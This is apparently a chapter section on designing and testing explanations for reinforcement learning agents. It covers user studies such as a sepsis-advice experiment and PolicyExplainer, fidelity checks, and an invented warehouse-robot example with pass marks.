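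*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors could improve imperfect advice. Because the cases had no right answer, the researchers asked five sepsis specialists to rate every treatment option for six difficult cases. They then gave 228 American doctors four to six of these cases, with advice on all but one. The advice came from a program that compared death rates among similar past patients, not from a reinforcement learning policy.

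| Advice shown | Doctors chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. They also did significantly better than doctors who saw options to avoid, but their advantage over unaided doctors was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Some doctors found it frustrating to receive several conflicting options, and many who saw what to avoid wanted to know what to do, although the researchers had expected the less direct formats to encourage independent thought.

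When the single recommendation was poor, doctors often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different level of vasopressor. These nearby treatments were much more likely to be top-rated than treatments further away. This result may depend on the six cases, because a slight adjustment to poor advice helps only if a better treatment is close by. Doctors were about as likely to adopt the exact recommendation when it was poor as when it was good, so they had not fully learned to tell the two apart.

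In the records of 6,928 other patients, the program's advice had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions overall, but this advantage disappeared among patients for whom the plausible treatments varied widely, where doctors most needed help. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest marking such cases on the screen. The mark would give doctors a reason to examine the patient again before accepting the dose, which the list of typical measurements in the prescription experiment could not do.

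## From a user's need to a tested explanation: a design procedure

The doctors in the prescription experiment had to decide how much fluid to give, but the explanation covered only how the program had grouped the patient. A designer who starts with the user's decision and works back to the explanation can catch such a mismatch before anyone writes code. The seven-step procedure below does this. Nobody has tested it as a whole, though parts of it come from published methods and the rest is inferred from the cases in earlier sections.

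| Step | From published methods | Inferred from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the user and the decision | The user's role and the phase of the agent's development | The particular decision that the explanation should improve |
| 2. Collect their questions | Interview prompts and lists of common questions | Asking "rather than what?" after every "why?" |
| 3. Find where each answer lies | A list of the things that may need explaining | Matching questions to the reward, state, expected future or past training |
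| 4. Choose the form and timing | Cards for users to sort; explanations in response to surprise | Extra cards for clips and rewards; a limit on interruptions |
| 5. Check fidelity | The distinction between convincing and accurate explanations | Checking the decisions that users ask about |
| 6. Test with a task | Task measures and a group without explanations | A pass mark chosen before the test |
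| 7. Revise | Repeated rounds of design with users | Returning to the step that failed |

### The user, the decision and the questions

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, divide work on an agent into four phases with different requirements:

| Phase | Main users | What explanations should be like |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Reinforcement learning experts | Comparable between versions; quick for a brief check, exhaustive for a deep one |
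| Learning | Domain experts and reinforcement learning experts | Clear to domain experts and part of a fluent exchange |
| Evaluation | Domain experts and reinforcement learning experts | Summaries that work for large models and allow comparison with untrained ones |
| Deployment | End users | Fast, concise and unobtrusive |

Domain experts, such as doctors, know the field but not the technology. Retzlaff and colleagues distinguish them from end users who cannot judge whether a policy is correct. They also recommend letting users ask questions or give feedback from the learning phase onwards.

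These requirements, which come from a literature survey and the researchers' judgement, narrow the choice of explanation but don't determine it. For example, the paper lists saliency maps for end users in deployment, but warns that such maps can create false trust. A designer therefore needs to name both the user and a decision, such as whether to take the wheel or which part of the training to change.

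The next step is to find out what people need to know to make that decision. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, worked with a team building a program to predict which patients were at risk of events such as unplanned hospital admission. They described the task to nine doctors and research nurses and asked what questions they would have about the program, why each mattered, and what a good answer would look like.

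The interviews produced 54 questions, between three and 12 per person. The person who asked 12 had extensive experience of AI, so designers may need to prompt novices more. She wanted to know why a patient was at risk so that she could address the cause or change the patient's care. An answer that mentioned only the patient's age might be accurate, but it would give her nothing she could change.

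Liao and colleagues suggest choosing priorities by counting similar questions or by discussing them as a team, but counting could be misleading. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collected 1,893 questions about household robots from 100 people. Questions about how a robot would handle difficult situations were less common, but people ranked them as the most important. Novices also asked different questions from more experienced users. It would be safer to recruit both groups and ask them to rank the questions by importance.

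Designers who cannot reach users can start with the question bank in *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), which draws on interviews with 20 design practitioners. But the bank's nine categories were meant for programs that make single predictions, and none covers an agent's rewards or what it expects to happen next.

### Where each answer lies

Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, identify three things that may need explaining: the sequence of decisions and what influenced it, the algorithm, and the environment, which includes the rewards and discount factor. For most of the questions in the earlier cases, a designer could use a more specific list:

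| Example question | Where the answer lies | Possible content |
|---|---|---|
| What is it trying to achieve? | Reward | The points for each type of event |
| Has it noticed the pedestrian? | State | What it observed, and what it would do if the pedestrian were absent |
| What does it think will happen if it keeps going? | Expected future | Predicted events or a simulated drive |
| Why is it so cautious near cyclists? | Past training | How often cyclists swerved during training |

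Some questions have answers in several places. The car's caution near cyclists could come from its training or from the collision penalty, so a developer would need to see both.

### Choosing a form and a time

Users can help choose the form of an explanation before anyone builds it. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) identified 12 forms of explanation that people could understand without technical knowledge. Eight show features, examples or rules, and the other four give background information, such as the program's accuracy. The researchers put each form on a card with made-up content and interviewed 32 people with no technical training in AI. The tasks were selling a house, checking diabetes risk, buying a self-driving car and studying birds for an exam.

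Participants first said what they would want to know. They then chose, ranked and combined cards, and could alter them or draw new ones. They judged that their chosen cards would meet their needs in 231 of 279 cases (83%). Paper cards are easy to change, and the researchers revised several after the first five interviews.

However, a card that looks useful may not help people make better decisions. Several of Jin and colleagues' participants found even a small decision tree confusing, but in Tambwekar and Gombolay's driving study, people predicted the car's behavior better with a tree than with text, even though they rated the text more useful. Many of Jin and colleagues' participants also assumed that the factors on a card caused the outcome, although the predictions relied largely on correlations. Card sorting is therefore better for shortlisting explanations than for choosing the final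 one. The method covers programs that make single predictions, so designers working with agents would need to add cards for video clips, expected rewards and simulated futures.

Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that people need explanations mainly when something surprises them. A program may not be able to predict what will surprise someone, so they suggest letting users ask for explanations. Someone working beside a moving robot may have no time to ask and needs explanations that are triggered automatically, like those that replaced the constant messages in Overcooked. Baier and colleagues still regard when to explain as an open question.

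Mueller and colleagues also advise designers to "build explanatory systems, not explanations", because an algorithm's first output is rarely enough. Users may need instructions, comparisons and a way to explore. Their scorecard has eight levels of support. It starts with no explanation, moves through highlighted features and examples of success, and ends with examples of failure, comparisons and diagnoses of failures. For a delivery robot, a highlighted obstacle would be near the bottom, while a clip of the robot hitting a similar obstacle, with the reason for the collision, would be near the top.

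Higher levels generally offer more useful information, but Mueller and colleagues don't claim that they always work better. They also warn that more information can increase trust without improving understanding. A sensible limit is to add a component only if it answers one of the users' questions.

### Checking, testing and revising

An explanation can have high fidelity overall but be wrong about the decisions that matter. Suppose a robot keeps going in 9,900 decisions and stops unexpectedly in 100. A surrogate that always predicts "keep going" would agree with the robot 99% of the time and be wrong about every stop. Designers should measure fidelity on the decisions users ask about. They should also change the cause the explanation gives and check whether the agent's action changes.

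Retzlaff and colleagues recommend measuring fidelity in every phase. They also suggest measures such as users' ratings of relevance, explanation length and generation time. None of these measures shows whether people make better decisions. Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed work on XRL from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measured this.

The test should therefore have right answers, as when Towers and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's goal. Designers should choose the pass mark in advance, based on how much harm a mistake could do. Otherwise, they may be tempted to treat any improvement as a success.

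If the explanation fails, asking participants to repeat it in their own words can help locate the problem. The form needs to change if they misread it, but if they understood it and still chose badly, the designers may have answered the wrong question. Designers can also check the explanation against the four complaints from Wu and colleagues' interviews.

### PolicyExplainer

Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, followed some of these steps in building PolicyExplainer, an interface for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. They began with a survey and emails to three researchers, each with at least four years' experience in the field. From their answers and earlier papers, they drew four design requirements:

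- Give an overview of the states, the policy and the expected rewards.
- Show individual states in a meaningful way.
- Let users question the agent.
- Let users choose which explanations to see, so they aren't overloaded.

The interface's designers consulted experts, although its intended users were non-experts. Three HIV researchers without a technical background in reinforcement learning later tried the interface on an agent that recommends drugs. They found it easy to use, but their suggestions included more annotations, confidence values instead of action values, and a way for the agent to adapt to a doctor's response. Interviewing such users before building the interface might have brought up these requests.

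PolicyExplainer answers questions with a decision tree trained to imitate the policy:

| Question | How the program finds the answer |
|---|---|
| Why this action? | It follows the tree's branches for the current state and lists the conditions. |
| Why not another action? | It finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action, and shows the conditions for both. |
| When does the agent take this action? | It shows the three sets of conditions that cover the most states. |

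Similarity is measured by the straight-line distance between two states' features, so a feature measured in thousands can outweigh one measured in tens unless the designer rescales the features.

The tree matched at least 99% of the agent's choices. Mishra and colleagues deliberately fitted it as closely as possible to a complete list of states, which was reasonable for their small simulated worlds. But the HIV measurements can take any value, so they had to select 568 important states. The 99% figure does not measure how well the tree would describe a patient outside that list.

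One of their examples also shows that the answer to a user's question may lie in the agent's rewards or training. A warehouse robot can carry two boxes but delivers them one at a time. If a user asks why it didn't pick up the second box, PolicyExplainer shows that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying none. That describes the robot's rule but not why the robot learned it. The cause might be the discount factor, since collecting the second box delays the 350 points for delivering the first. A developer would have to investigate the rewards and training to find out.

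Mishra and colleagues compared PolicyExplainer, which explains visually, with an older method that writes explanations as text. Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used both. For both ease of understanding and mental effort, every student rated PolicyExplainer more favorably than any student rated the text. However, the older method listed every condition that applied, while PolicyExplainer showed only a few at a time, so the students may have preferred it because its explanations were shorter, not because they were visual.

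The researchers also measured how long students took to feel they understood each explanation. They could not compare the times fairly because students gave up on some of the text explanations. More importantly, the students did not have to answer any questions about the agent, so the study cannot show whether they understood it correctly. The students also reported more trust in the agent, but the researchers did not test whether that trust was appropriate.

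### Users, methods or fidelity first

Jin and colleagues object to starting from users' requirements alone, because users may ask for something no method can provide, as happened in a project they cite to design a clinical decision tool. They also criticise earlier approaches, including *Questioning the AI*, for choosing an explanation based on users' requirements without getting users' feedback on the design before building it.

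Liao and colleagues' later process partly addresses this objection, because designers and engineers together match questions to available methods, then revise the design, preferably with users. The remaining disagreement is mainly about when to consider what is feasible. If designers show people cards first, people may ask only for what is on them. Jin and colleagues avoided this by asking participants what they wanted to know before showing them any cards.

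Their test did not show that the chosen explanations were feasible. A method may exist for each form of explanation, but the cards contained made-up content, and a real program might produce something less clear or less accurate. Designers should replace the made-up content with real output as early as possible.

Designers who start from users can also go wrong by copying how users think instead of answering their questions. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake online reviews, then used the answers to guide a language model in explaining a detection program's verdicts. In a test with 166 people, participants preferred these explanations to highlighted words on all six measures, including trust.

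The researchers did not check whether the explanations were faithful to the program. An explanation might mention that a review lacks personal detail because people look for that, even though the program's output depended on something else. The six ratings were also hard to tell apart. Satisfaction and understanding correlated at about 0.99, so they may have reflected one general impression.

Those who put fidelity first worry about this danger. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats pursuing convincing explanations as an ethical issue, because users want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. The concern has some experimental support. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two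 studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong.

Fidelity does not determine which question an explanation should answer, though. Some simplification is also unavoidable, and *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) notes that some researchers accept approximate explanations for particular users and tasks. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) offers a useful limit: an explanation may leave things out, but what it includes must be true, and the checks should be stricter when more is at stake.

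These positions are therefore compatible if users supply the questions, engineers determine which answers they can produce, and the team rejects any answer that fails the fidelity check.

### An invented example: the robot that stops in the aisle

Suppose a warehouse robot sometimes stops at a junction between aisles when nobody is nearby. Its developer has to decide what to repair, and a floor worker has to decide whether to walk past it. When the design team interviews them, the developer asks, "Why did it stop here rather than drive on?" The worker asks, "Will it stay still while I pass?" The figures in this example are invented.

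The robot loses 1 point for each second it waits and 2,000 points for coming too close to a person. Waiting usually takes five seconds and costs 5 points. At this junction, the real chance of coming too close is 0.2%, so driving on should have an expected cost of 4 points. Three different faults could raise that to 8 and make the robot stop:

| Fault | Where it lies | Penalty | Chance the robot expects | Expected cost of driving on |
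|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2,000 | 0.2% | 4 |
| Shiny wrapping looks like a person | State | 2,000 | 0.4% | 8 |
| Someone set the penalty too high | Reward | 4,000 | 0.2% | 8 |
| Simulated workers stepped out too often | Past training | 2,000 | 0.4% | 8 |

A reward bar would show the same 8 points for all three faults. The developer needs to see the penalty and the expected chance separately, then remove the wrapping from the sensor data to see whether that chance falls. Comparing how often people stepped out in training and in the warehouse would reveal the third fault. The engineers must check early that they can provide this information, because Yau and colleagues' method of recording expected events has to run during training.

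The worker only needs to know whether there is time to cross, which a green light could show. But the robot chooses a new action every half-second, so a light based only on its current choice could soon be wrong, like the announcements in Overcooked that the agent did not follow. The engineers therefore lock the wheels for eight seconds whenever the light turns green. The light turns red after four seconds, leaving another four for anyone who has already started to cross. This makes the light reliable but adds about three seconds to a normal stop.

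| | Developer | Floor worker |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did it stop here rather than drive on? | Will it stay still while I pass? |
| Content | The penalty, the expected chance, and how often people stepped out in training and in the warehouse | Whether there is time to cross |
| Form | A replay with sensor data that the developer can edit | A light visible from every side |
| Timing | On request, after the stop | As soon as the robot stops |
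| Fidelity check | Confirm that correcting the supposed cause prevents the stop | Compare the light with wheel movements in 10,000 stops |
| Pass mark | At least 27 of 36 faults identified, and at least eight more than with ordinary logs | No crossings on red in 300 trials, and crossings in at least 80% of green-light trials |

In the developer's test, 12 developers each diagnose six planted faults, three with the new display and three with ordinary logs. Guessing among the three types of fault would give about 12 correct answers out of 36 with each tool.

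For the worker's test, 30 workers each see ten red lights and ten green ones in a simulator. If workers crossed on red 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 300 independent trials would be about 5%. A perfect result would therefore suggest a lower rate, though one person's trials are not fully independent. Even a rate well below 1% could be dangerous in a busy warehouse, so the robot would still need its emergency brake. The requirement for green lights prevents the team from passing the test with a light that is always red.

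Suppose the developers identify 29 faults with the new display and 17 with the logs, which is a pass. The workers cross on red nine times, and two people who cannot tell red from green make eight of those mistakes. The display gives the right information, but in a form these two cannot read. The team adds a walking figure to the green light and a raised hand to the red one, then tests the new version with different workers, including some who are colour-blind. An average satisfaction rating might have missed the problem, because most workers had no trouble with the colours.
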